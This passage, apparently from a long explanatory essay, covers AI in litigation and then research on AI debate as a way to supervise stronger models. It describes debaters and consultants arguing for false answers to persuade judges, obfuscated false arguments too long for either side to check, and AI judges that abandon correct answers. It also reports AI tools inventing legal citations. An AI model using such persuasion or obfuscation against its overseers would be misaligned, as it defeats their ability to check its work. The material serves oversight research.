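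The higher dismissal rate could arise because AI leads more people with weaker claims to sue, even if it makes no one's complaint worse. Suppose that without AI, 100 people would have sued and courts would have dismissed 54 of their cases. With AI, these people write better complaints and courts dismiss only 50, but 50 more people with weaker claims also sue, and courts dismiss 42 of their cases. The overall dismissal rate is then 92 out of 150, or 61%. *The New Pro Se* found that the flagged complaints were substantially more likely to come from people who appeared to be suing for the first time, which fits this explanation.

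Unequal data is harder to overcome. An insurer that has handled ten thousand burst pipes can use an AI model to search its old files and learn which arguments worked before which judge and how little similar owners accepted to settle. The café owner can use the same model, but she has records of only one flood. Published judgments would give her some of this information, but settlements are often confidential. The insurer's private files may become more valuable as models improve, because reading all of them becomes practical.

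Money still matters even if the model is free, because someone has to check what it writes. The insurer can pay a lawyer to read every decision in a draft, while the owner may not even have access to a database that contains them. But resources don't guarantee careful checking. In the Mississippi case, the city's lawyer had a specialized tool and a firm policy on checking, yet her side cited four missing decisions, while Withers's lawyer, who practiced alone, cited two.

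People also differ in how well they use the tools. For *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) surveyed 380 Indian law students and found that few had formal training in AI. Students who had come across invented citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had never come across one. This suggests that people learn to check after encountering inventions, but more careful students may just notice more of them. Some people still don't check after a mistake. Withers's lawyer apologized to Aycock in January 2026 and submitted more material invented by AI to a bankruptcy court about two months later.

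John and colleagues also tested how confident AI tools were when they gave wrong answers about Indian contract law. Meta AI made confident errors 31.7% of the time, Perplexity 15.0% and ChatGPT 6.7%. Meta AI often applied outdated rules, yet rated its own confidence at 9.1 out of 10 on average. An opponent who knows the law would notice an outdated rule, but a self-represented litigant who checks the answer with the same tool may get the same mistake again.

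### The spending race

Even if AI makes litigation cheaper for both sides, they may not spend less. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork* reports that Shah and Levy predict an "arms race" between plaintiffs without lawyers and opponents who have them, with each case taking up more of the court's time.

A standard economic model of contests shows when they are likely to be right. Suppose the owner is right and $10,000 is at stake. She puts x units of effort into the case, such as pages of useful argument, and the plumber puts in y. Her chance of winning is 3xʳ/(3xʳ + yʳ). The 3 represents the strength of the truth, so with equal effort she wins 75% of the time. The exponent r measures how strongly extra effort by either side affects the result.

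Each side keeps spending until another dollar would add only a dollar to its expected winnings. If the owner wins with probability p, each side spends r × p × (1 − p) × $10,000, or about $940 when r is 0.5.

The price of a page does not appear in this formula. If AI cuts it from $100 to $10, each side in this model still spends $940, using the savings to file 94 pages instead of about nine. The owner still wins 75% of the time, and the judge has ten times as much to read.

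Spending rises if AI also makes extra effort count for more. This could happen if a longer AI search keeps finding useful evidence after a human researcher would have run out of ideas. The table shows what happens when r doubles, first when a useful page costs both sides the same, and then when it costs the owner twice as much because she takes longer to get a good answer from the same model.

| How much effort counts | Price of a page | Each side spends | Owner's chance of winning |
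|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | Same for both | $940 | 75% |
| r = 1 | Same for both | $1,875 | 75% |
| r = 0.5 | Twice as high for the owner | $1,090 | 68% |
| r = 1 | Twice as high for the owner | $2,400 | 60% |

With equal prices, the parties spend twice as much and the outcome stays the same, but with unequal prices the outcome also gets worse. Both sides have the same AI and the owner's disadvantage in skill hasn't grown, but it hurts her more because effort now matters more. If the plumber had paid double instead, the same change would have helped the owner, so in this model the effect on accuracy depends on whether the side that is right is also better at using AI.

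A page limit can stop the two sides from competing to file more pages. Suppose AI has cut the price to $10 a page for the plumber and $20 for the owner, and the court allows each side 20 pages. For either value of r, both sides use all 20 pages. The owner spends $400, the plumber spends $200, and the owner again wins 75% of the time. The limit removes the plumber's advantage in volume, but the owner wins this often only if she can fill her 20 pages with arguments as good as his.

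## AI debates before human judges and weaker AI judges

Researchers who stage AI debates know the right answer, and they can give both sides the same model and the same number of words. They can therefore measure how often a judge is right after hearing two equally assisted opponents, which nobody has measured in court. Their results range from large gains in judges' accuracy to losses.

### Stories the judge has not read

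*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used people as stand-ins for future AI systems. Nineteen people, most from New York University's debate team, took part as debaters and judges. Each question was about a science-fiction story roughly 28,000 characters long. The debaters could read the story, while the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that the software marked as genuine.

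Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after a consultancy in which the consultant's answer was picked at random. If debate made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time (p = 0.04), which is below the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

The researchers also examined why judges made mistakes. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key passage from a consultant who was defending the wrong answer. In a debate, the opponent has read the same story and can quote the passage. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the debater with the right answer had missed useful evidence, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other.

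When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers, so judges hardly needed an opponent to expose them. When GPT-4 was the consultant, judges were right 87% of the time if it defended the wrong answer and only 74% of the time if it defended the right one.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) did find a gain with AI debaters, reported in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They used the same collection of stories and had copies of GPT-4 Turbo argue both sides. The first two rows of the table come from the 2023 experiment and the last two from the 2024 one.

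| Who judged whom | Judge alone | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judging people | – | 74% | 84% |
| People judging GPT-4 | – | 80% | 78% |
| People judging GPT-4 Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models judging GPT-4 Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues then made the debaters more persuasive without training them. The model wrote up to 16 versions of each argument, and a second model picked the one most likely to persuade the judge. Judges became more accurate when both debaters had this help, but less accurate when a lone consultant had it. A consultant defends the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would be right only half the time, and a more persuasive consultant moves the judge closer to that level of accuracy.

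The debate result is the most direct evidence that equal assistance can widen the advantage of arguing for the truth. The researchers gave each debater two ratings on the Elo scale used in chess, one for defending right answers and one for defending wrong ones. A player who leads by d points is expected to win with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), so a 200-point lead means an expected win rate of 76%. Every model was rated higher when defending the right answer, and the gap was larger for more persuasive debaters.

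The verified quotations probably explain much of this. A debater who is right can search harder for the passage that settles the question, while one who is wrong can find only misleading passages. Human judges who chose the wrong answer after a debate usually did so because the debater with the right answer had picked poor quotations. Both debaters also had access to the whole story, argued for opposite answers and could not pass off an invented quotation as verified. Milgrom and Roberts found that, under similar conditions, competition can reveal the truth even to a naive judge.

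Khan and colleagues warn that the result depends on verified quotations. Without them, the debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story, and a judge who had never read the original could not tell.

### When the judge can see everything

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on a wider range of tasks, including some where the judge had all the material the debaters had. The judges were AI models weaker than the debaters. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant's answer was assigned at random. Judges did better with debate than when answering alone if the text was hidden from them, but results were mixed if it was not.

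Matching the accuracy of a judge working alone is a harder test for debate than beating consultancy. Consultancy is easy to beat when the consultant's answer is assigned at random. If a model can answer 90% of the questions correctly and may choose which answer to defend, a judge who always believes it will be right up to 90% of the time. The researchers also tried letting the AI choose, and judges were still convinced of the wrong answer less often with debate than with consultancy.

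*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), by Salman Rahman and colleagues, addressed another problem, which is that judges often have strong opinions before they hear any arguments. The researchers selected 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific articles, and recruited judges with differing beliefs. They also tested AI judges on claims about the climate. Debate again did better than consultancy, though human judges gained less than in the next experiment.

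### People who change their minds

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues published the largest comparison so far of human and AI judges in debates between copies of one model. They recruited about 690 people online and kept the answers of 507 across five experiments. No one had a text that was hidden from the others. The unfamiliar topics included supersonic aircraft, mirror-image molecules and exascale computers.

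Each participant first chose between two general statements, for example that humans have or have not built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound. The next choice was more specific, such as whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or had only paid for exploratory research and then given up. The participant then read a debate about the specific question, or questioned a consultant, and answered again.

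Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who read a debate and then answered the same question (p = 0.028, corrected for the number of tests). Among the 80 who questioned a consultant, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

The comparison is complicated by the groups' different starting points, 41% correct for debate and 51.3% for consultancy. Of the 54 people in the debate group who started with the wrong answer, 19 switched to the right one, while only 4 of the 38 who started with the right answer gave it up. Guessing again would also move a group that started at 41% towards 50%, but it would make people abandon right answers as readily as wrong ones. After consultancy, 16 of 39 wrong answers became right and 18 of 41 right answers became wrong, which is roughly what guessing would produce. If the debate group had started at 51.3% and switched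 answers at the same rates as it actually did, it would have finished at about 63%.

So debate probably helped people distinguish true from false, but it did not make them good judges. With only 92 people, the final accuracy of 57.6% was not reliably better than chance or the consultancy group's 48.8%. Accuracy among people who had started with the false general belief rose from 20% to 44%, but most of them were still wrong, and the rise was not significant on its own.

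Consultancy raised people's confidence more than their accuracy. On a scale from 0 to 100, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 after a consultancy and from 58 to 68 after a debate. Confident judges were still more likely to be right after a debate. In a larger pool of debate judges, 61% were right overall, compared with 74% of those whose confidence was at least 75. A supervisor could act on the confident verdicts and check the rest another way.

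Another 89 people read a debate about one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. Their accuracy was 50.6% before and 58.4% after, which was not a significant difference (p = 1.0). The data are too imprecise to show whether the benefit carries over to related questions. The researchers suggest that it does, since both debate groups finished at about the same level, but the data are compatible with a true difference between the groups of as much as 15 points in one direction or 13 in the other.

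### AI judges that already know the answer

In the same experiment, AI models judged the debates. The table adds the share of right answers that the judge gave up and the share of wrong answers that it corrected, both calculated from the published figures. The models in the table had no instructions to hold any particular belief.

| Judge | Right before | Right after | Right answers given up | Wrong answers corrected | p |
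|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 11% | 35% | 0.028 |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 44% | 41% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% | 1% | 43% | 0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% | 10% | 18% | 0.068 |
| GPT-4o, debate | 86.4% | 84.8% | 6% | 30% | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, debate | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0% | 43% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate | 91.8% | 91.3% | 6% | 63% | 1.0 |

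Among these models, only GPT-5.2's gain is statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4's loss narrowly misses the usual threshold, so it suggests harm but doesn't establish it. After consultancy, the same model fell significantly, from 84.4% to 76.6%.

The two rates help explain why a debate that improves one judge can harm another. If a share s of a judge's answers is right at first, and she gives up a share g of her right answers and corrects a share c of her wrong ones, her new share of right answers is s(1 − g) + (1 − s)c. This is higher than s only if s is below c/(c + g). For the people who read debates, that limit is 77%. Claude Sonnet 4 gave up right answers about as often as they did, roughly one time in ten, but it started with far more right answers. A judge who started with 85% right and switched answers at the human rates would fall to 81%.

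This doesn't fully explain Claude Sonnet 4's result, because the model also corrected a smaller share of its mistakes. A well-informed model's few mistakes may be harder to correct. Still, a debate with the same arguments and the same power to persuade can lower accuracy just because the judge was usually right already. GPT-5.2 avoided this loss because it almost never switched away from a right answer.

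Small models tended to favor whichever argument came first, even without any instilled belief. Llama-3.1-8B was right 83% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42% of the time when it came second. For Gemma-3-4B, the figures were 68% and 27%, and its overall accuracy fell significantly, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Running every debate in both orders stops either side from benefiting overall, but it doesn't make the judge more accurate. A judge that always favored the first speaker would be right exactly half the time. A supervisor could at least detect this bias by checking whether verdicts change with the order, and discard those that do.

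The researchers also tried to give AI judges more room to improve by instructing them to hold a true or false general belief, and average accuracy then started near 50%. Debate raised it from 50.3% to 60.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 53.8% to 60.9% for GPT-4o, both significant gains, while accuracy hardly changed for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4. These figures are harder to interpret because the researchers had told the judges both to answer from an assigned point of view and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that kept its view may just have been following the first instruction.

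### Panels of judges

Carro and colleagues assembled 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate and took each group's majority vote. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When votes were weighted by confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. The improvement after the debate was significant with both methods (p = 0.028).

The researchers formed these groups afterwards from people who had answered individually, so the result shows the effect of combining separate answers by vote, not how a real panel behaves. Weighting the votes by confidence added little, since the difference between 62.5% and 65.3% is two groups out of 72.

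Majority voting improves accuracy only when individual judges are more likely to be right than wrong. If three judges are each right with probability p and make independent mistakes, the majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³, which is 65% when p is 60% but 43% when p is 45%. Most people in the groups were wrong before the debate, so the debate had to raise individual accuracy above 50% before voting could help.

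Discussion was less useful than counting votes. In another experiment, people read a debate and then discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes. Accuracy rose from 52.0% before the debate to 63.0% after it, but the gain was not statistically significant after correction. During the discussion, confidence rose by another five points, but accuracy did not improve and was 62.2% afterward.

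When the judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with different instilled beliefs, discussion mainly led them to conform. In panels of three, 25.1% of the judges in the minority changed their answer, compared with 8.2% of those in the majority. Requiring agreement lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, mostly because panels whose majority had been right gave up the right answer during discussion.

Minorities that were right also seemed to give way more often than minorities that were wrong (25.8% vs. 17.7% in panels of three, and 16.5% vs. 8.6% in panels of seven). In panels of three, this difference was not significant after correction (p = 0.55 for the plain comparison, and p = 0.22 after allowing for the judges' confidence). A real difference would be alarming, because it would mean that the false position was more persuasive among equals.

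The pattern reversed in mixed panels, where different models played people of different backgrounds. In panels of seven, 11.1% of correct minority judges switched to the wrong answer, while 27.8% of mistaken ones switched to the right answer, a significant reversal. Discussion also raised the accuracy of these panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. The researchers changed the models and the assigned backgrounds together, so either could be responsible. Adding more judges had no reliable effect on final accuracy, and a panel of seven copies of one model will still reach the wrong verdict if most of them share the same error.

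### A critic who is free to agree

In the debates described so far, one debater always had to defend the false answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) dropped that requirement. One model, the proposer, solved a problem and argued for its solution. A second copy of the model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The judge could see both the problem and the solution, so neither debater had hidden evidence.

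The problems came from programming contests and a set of visual logic puzzles, and the researchers could check every solution automatically. They scored judges by macro-F1. For wrong solutions, F1 combines the share that the judge catches with the share of its "wrong" verdicts that are justified. Macro-F1 averages this with the same measure for correct solutions, which keeps a judge from scoring well by approving everything. If 70% of the solutions are correct, such a judge has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of only 41%.

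Debate beat consultancy by 7 to 16 points for three of the five model pairs and made no measurable difference for the other two. For those three pairs, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions they rejected stayed about the same.

The successful pairs differed from the others in having a critic that was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and a judge that checked the critic's claims. These judges checked for themselves in 91% to 100% of the correctly judged debates that the researchers reviewed. In the two pairs without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge. One of these judges checked 82% of the time after consultancies, but only 31% of the time when a critic took part. It treated the critic's disagreement as testimony and summarized it.

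Because both conditions held in three pairs and both failed in two, the experiment can't show which condition matters more. Five pairs are also too few to establish a general law. The size of the gain also depended on the wording of the judge's instructions. For one pair, it fell from 14 points to 7 when the instructions were simpler. Still, the conditions make sense, because a judge can't learn from a critic who knows no more than she does, and she can't tell a good objection from a bad one without checking.

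In the successful pairs, judges who heard the critic scored within three points of the critic. Debate raised judges to about the critic's level but not beyond it, so a flaw the critic misses will probably go unnoticed.

Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's first statement. Verdicts with and without later rebuttals agreed in 94% to 99% of cases. Replies matter more in Fluet and Lanzi's model, where they protect honest witnesses from unfair questioning, because the judge in that model has to guess what an awkward answer means. A judge who is given an input on which a program supposedly fails can work through it herself and check the objection without a reply. The critic also did not have to attack correct solutions, so there were fewer unfair objections to answer.

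### Settling the disagreement

The critic in that experiment was already closer to a neutral examiner than to a hired lawyer. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, went further and told two different models to look for the truth together, somewhat like the neutral lawyers in the 1973 experiment. The models first answered a hard multiple-choice question independently. If they disagreed and one of them was right, they had up to five turns to find the source of their disagreement, and either could adopt the other's answer. In the debate version, neither could change sides.

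Over 620 disagreements, weak judges were right 62.1% of the time after a cooperative discussion, 57.0% after seeing two independent arguments with no exchange between the models, and 49.2% after a debate. Alone, they had been right only 19.6% of the time, but they had to choose from the full list of answers, while the debaters narrowed it down to two, one of them right. A random choice between those two would be right half the time, so on average the debates helped the judge only by narrowing the list.

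With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the two advisers, the weakest judges were 6.3 points more accurate after cooperation than after debate, while stronger judges were 3.7 and 2.8 points less accurate. Stronger judges can apparently learn something from opposing arguments that they would miss when the advisers agree.

In the cooperative discussion, the judge hardly supervised the models. They reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and in a check with GPT-4o-mini as judge, the judge then accepted their answer at least 99.5% of the time. Accuracy therefore depended on which model changed its answer. GPT-4o did so in 86% of its recorded moves, so the result was mostly Claude Sonnet 4's answer. Averaged over all the tests, the better model in each pair was initially right 64.6% of the time, so a judge who knew which model was better and always accepted its initial answer would have been more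 accurate than the cooperative discussion.

Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are broadly honest and follow instructions. They acknowledge that two models can agree on a wrong answer, whereas in a debate someone at least has the task of objecting. A café owner and a plumber who had to agree on one version of events might reach the truth faster, but only if neither had anything to hide.

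### Why two copies are not equal opponents

Two copies of one model have the same beliefs, so when they have to defend opposite sides, one of them is usually arguing for what the model thinks is true. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested whether this matters.

One study used 145 moral dilemmas and other contentious questions that four models each answered consistently when asked several times in different words. The models then debated one another, and Claude 3.5 Haiku decided who won. All four were more persuasive when they defended what they believed. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments without seeing the debate, it rated those that went against the debater's beliefs as clearer and more relevant.

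A model may put more work into a position it finds hard to defend, and still lose. The judge may also have favored positions it already agreed with. It picked the same side of a given question in about 85% of the simultaneous debates, regardless of which debater defended it. Models trained on similar data often share opinions, so a debater arguing for its own belief may often have been arguing for the judge's too. These questions have no agreed right answer, so the experiment can't show whether the advantage favors the truth.

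Where there is a right answer, the advantage would favor whatever the model believes. Suppose the copy defending the model's belief wins 75% of the time. If the model is right about 90% of the questions, the judge is right 0.9 × 75% + 0.1 × 25%, or 70% of the time. If the model is right about only 60% of them, the judge's accuracy falls to 55%. On the questions the model gets wrong, the judge is right only 25% of the time, and those are the ones where she most needs a debater to argue against the model's belief.

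Using two different models would not make the debate equal either, since one may argue better. In the 2025 experiment, OpenAI's o3 won more than 70% of its debates. Researchers can at least have each model defend both sides and average the results. They should also avoid letting one side speak second in every round, because when the debaters spoke one after the other, the judge favored the second speaker, who could answer an argument in the same round and have the last word.

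### What would reconcile the results

Most of the results are consistent with the idea that a debate helps when it gives the judge information that she lacks and can check. Judges who had not read the stories lacked almost all the relevant information and could easily check verified quotations, so they gained the most. People who knew little about supersonic aircraft also had much to learn, but they gained less because they could not confirm that the Concorde entered service in 1976 and had to rely on which account sounded better. Claude Sonnet 4 probably had most of the facts already, so the debate mainly gave it reasons to doubt them.

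Carro and colleagues propose a related explanation, that debate works best when the debaters are moderately stronger than the judge. Kenton and colleagues had found that without hidden information, debate could reduce accuracy both when the judge was much weaker than the debaters and when the judge and debaters were the same model. The smallest models and Claude Sonnet 4 lost accuracy, which fits this pattern. The human judges fit it less well, because they gained accuracy even though the gap between them and Claude Opus 4.5 was presumably the largest in the experiment.

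The size of the gap between the debaters and the judge may matter less than how the judge evaluates arguments. A small model that prefers whichever argument comes first gains nothing from better arguments. A person may know less about the subject than the debaters and still notice that one has answered a point and the other has avoided it. In the two-number illustration, better debaters can widen the difference between the true case and the false one, but a judge who reads carelessly adds enough noise to hide it.

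An experiment could separate these explanations by using the same questions throughout while varying whether the judge can see the source material, whether software verifies the debaters' quotations, and whether the debaters know more than the judge. Each judge would answer alone first, so that the researchers could count how often judges gave up right answers as well as how often they corrected wrong ones. The researchers would also include a condition in which the two debaters argue independently, without replying to each other, to test whether judges gain from the replies or just from hearing a second opinion.

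All of these experiments used models older than those in use in December 2026, some by several generations. This matters most for the discouraging results about AI judges, which come largely from models that have since been replaced. In the experiment with the free critic, the three pairs that gained from debate were also the most capable, so current models may check an opponent's claims more reliably. Current models also know more before a debate begins, which leaves less for it to add on simple factual questions. Researchers will need harder questions to find out whether debate still helps.

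## Arguments too complex for either side to check

In most of the AI debates described so far, a judge could follow both sides from beginning to end. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) considered larger questions, such as whether a proof of several thousand pages is sound. Their case for debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, the judge doesn't have to check the whole proof, because an honest debater can point to the step that fails.

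### Following a dispute down to one number

The 2018 paper includes an example about counting prime numbers. In a smaller version of it, one debater, Alice, claims that there are 26 primes between 1 and 100, and the other, Bob, says she is wrong. The judge can test whether a single number is prime but doesn't have time to test a hundred.

Alice therefore has to say how many primes there are in each half of the range. Her two counts must add up to 26, and the true total is 25, so at least one count is false. Bob points to a false count, and Alice has to divide that half in the same way.

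| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 25 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 10 |
| 76–100 | 5 | 4 |
| 89–100 | 3 | 2 |
| 95–100 | 2 | 1 |
| 98–100 | 1 | 0 |
| 98–99 | 1 | 0 |
| 99 | 1 | 0 |

After seven splits, Alice is committed to saying that 99 is prime. The judge divides 99 by 3 and rules for Bob. If Alice had given the correct total, 25, and a true count at every split, Bob would have had no false count to point to. A dispute about the first billion numbers would take only about 30 splits.

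Irving and colleagues proved a general version of this. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can make only quick checks can rule on any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, even if it takes an astronomically long time.

They also ran a small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge, an image classifier, saw only six pixels of each picture and named the right digit 59.4% of the time when those pixels were random. When an honest and a lying debater took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name a false digit in advance, and 74.4% of the time if the liar didn't. Alice's counts commit her in the same way that naming a digit commits the liar.

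In the prime example, Bob has the harder job. He can tell which half contains the false count only if he knows how many primes are really in it. Counting them is easy for a range of 100 numbers but impractical for a range that runs to numbers with hundreds of digits. The proof avoids this difficulty by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

### A flaw that neither side can find

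Suppose Alice claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can learn from a fast test that the number has factors, but no known method would find them in a reasonable time. Alice divides the possible factors into two ranges and says that neither contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these statements is false but can't tell which, so he has to guess, both here and at each later division.

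An obfuscated argument is a false argument with so many steps that neither side can point to the one that fails. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that such arguments had appeared in debates between people at OpenAI. The debaters argued about physics problems involving icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. The judges had passed a test of attention and critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics question wrong.

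The researchers had already changed the rules to stop several other tricks. To prevent evasive answers, for example, they made both sides state their claims in a fixed format. When a dishonest debater used ambiguous words and chose the meaning later, they let the opponent question the debater's teammate, who had not seen how the debate continued. But they found no rule that stopped obfuscated arguments, and they could construct such arguments for every physics question they studied.

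Making such an argument takes little skill. To defend a false answer, Alice picks a related statement that is about as likely to be true as false. She then argues that the statement is true and that it implies her answer. Exactly one of these claims is false, but Bob doesn't know which, because he doesn't know whether the statement is true. Alice can defend each claim with two more in the same way, making four claims, one of which is false. After seven rounds there are 128 claims, and each has less than a 1% chance of being the false one.

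Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could probably recognize the trick in the example about factors, since the honest proof looks so different. The physics arguments were harder to recognize, partly because honest arguments could also be long and fragile. Two honest arguments that they wrote out less than halfway already had about 30 claims each. At the points where the debaters disagreed most, one was about 100% confident in a claim and the other 96%, and few judges can tell those apart.

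An honest expert may also know the answer for reasons that are hard to break into steps. An experienced plumber might be 90% sure from one look that a valve was loose, but unable to write an argument a café owner could check line by line. Barnes and Christiano had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so they showed that the problem occurs but not how often.

### A hundred steps with one false one

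Suppose Alice's argument depends on every one of its 100 steps, exactly one step is false, and neither debater has any idea which. If Bob challenges a step at random, he has a 1% chance of finding the false one. Each step looks 99% likely to be true, so a judge who treated the steps as independent would give the argument a 37% chance of being sound (0.99^100), even though the false step makes it unsound.

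Bob can't solve this by reading all 100 steps, because each step is a conclusion that rests on a further argument. For example, nobody can confirm a short claim like "There is no factor in this range" just by reading it.

Now suppose that half of the arguments the judge hears are sound and half have one false step. Bob always says there is a flaw, and the judge checks the one step he challenges. If that step holds, she accepts the argument. She is right about every sound argument, but right about a flawed one only if Bob happens to challenge the false step. The table shows what happens as Bob gets better at narrowing down where the flaw is.

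| Steps Bob still suspects | Chance he picks the false one | Judge is right overall |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 50.5% |
| 50 | 2% | 51% |
| 10 | 10% | 55% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

Most of the benefit comes once Bob can locate the flaw exactly or nearly so. Ruling out half of the steps adds only half a percentage point to the judge's accuracy. Equal assistance may not achieve even that. If a better model lets Bob rule out nine steps in ten, but also lets Alice write an argument of 1,000 steps, he is left with 100 steps that might contain the flaw and a 1% chance of picking the right one.

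The judge could instead reject any argument that the opponent says has a hidden flaw. But dishonest opponents would then say this about every sound argument, and she would again be right half the time.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still described the problem as an area of active research. Barnes and Christiano had concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to overturn it. Researchers have since built a debate protocol around each condition.

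### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids hidden flaws by making Alice write out her complete argument in steps that a person could judge one at a time. In the simplest version, Bob reads all of it and names a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Bob does about as much work as Alice, and if the argument has 100 steps, the judge does a hundredth of that.

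The method is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. The honest debater's effort grows only moderately with the length of the argument, and the number of human judgments doesn't grow at all. The honest side wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, because the opponent still has to write the false step where Bob can read it.

The honest side must meet two demanding conditions. It must be able to predict accurately how a person would judge any step, and its full argument must be short enough to write. For a large piece of software, Alice would have to explain why every part of the code works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument that people can judge may be far longer than the AI's own reasoning. If the number of steps were cubed, for example, an AI that needed 1,000 steps to find an answer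 would need a billion to justify it.

The 2023 paper also has a version for individual steps that people disagree about. In its example, an AI reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study and says that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, a sample of people judge the study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

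The sample size depends on how strongly small errors in the steps affect the conclusion, but not on how many steps there are. It can still be very large. Suppose an error of one percentage point in every step can change the final probability by at most one point. The constants in the published protocol then require roughly 20 million judgments of the disputed step. A practical version would need to work with far fewer.

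### Letting Bob say how unsure he is

Prover-estimator debate is meant for arguments that are too long to write out. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, go back to dividing a claim into parts, but Bob no longer has to find the false part. Alice, the prover, breaks up the claim and chooses where to look more closely. Bob, the estimator, only assigns probabilities. The debate proceeds as follows:

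1. Alice says whether the main claim is true, and Bob gives the probability that it is.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right, and breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another. These imply a new probability for the claim that Alice has just broken up.
4. Alice gains the difference between Bob's old and new probabilities if she named the right direction, and loses it if she named the wrong one. If she said "about right", nothing changes hands. Bob's score is always the opposite of hers.
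5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2. In the last round, a person's judgment takes the place of Bob's new probability.

For example, suppose Bob gives a claim a probability of 60% and Alice says that is too low. She gains 0.3 if his probabilities for the subclaims imply 90%, and loses 0.1 if they imply 50%. The stakes rise each round. Alice also receives a small reward at the start if her answer matches a random draw from Bob's first estimate, so she has a reason to give an answer that an honest Bob would believe.

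In the 100-step argument, Bob gives the main claim a probability of zero. He says exactly one step is false and each is 99% likely to be true. His numbers are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from the comparison. She then picks a step and says 99% is too low. If a person judges that step next, Alice gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other. On average she gains nothing, because she doesn't know where the flaw is either.

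This effectively moves the burden of proof from Bob to Alice. Under the 2018 rules, Bob loses if neither side can find the flaw, whereas in prover-estimator debate, Alice loses if neither side can show that Bob's doubts are misplaced. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare Bob to a code reviewer who can't find a bug but can say where bugs are likely and ask for tests.

Bob's effort stays comparable to Alice's because he needs only probabilities that she can't tell from the truth on average. To construct these probabilities, the proof starts with Bob giving every combination of answers the same probability, then adjusts his numbers whenever Alice's strategy could exploit an error in them. The proof shows that a limited number of adjustments is enough.

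The word "comparable" needs two qualifications. First, the bound on Bob's effort includes a factor of 8 for every subclaim in a round, or 64 for two subclaims but more than a billion for ten, so Alice has to break claims into only a few pieces at a time. Second, the adjustments require knowing the right answers, so the proof shows that a suitable Bob exists but not how to build him.

### What stability demands

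A dishonest Bob could say the same things about a sound argument. If all 100 steps are true and he gives each one a 99% chance of being true, Alice can gain only 0.01 by challenging any of them, even though he is completely wrong about the main claim. To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that Alice can find a stable way to break up her claim.

Stability means that small errors in the parts can't add up to a large error in the whole. More exactly, a breakdown is ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing whenever each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong. The smaller ρ is, the more robust the argument. The table gives approximate values for three arguments, two of which rely on a majority of 99 studies.

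| Alice's argument | Errors needed to overturn it | Chance that a random check finds one | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 studies support the claim | 17 | 26% | 4 |
| 50 of 99 studies support the claim | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| All 100 steps must hold | 1 | 1% | 100 |

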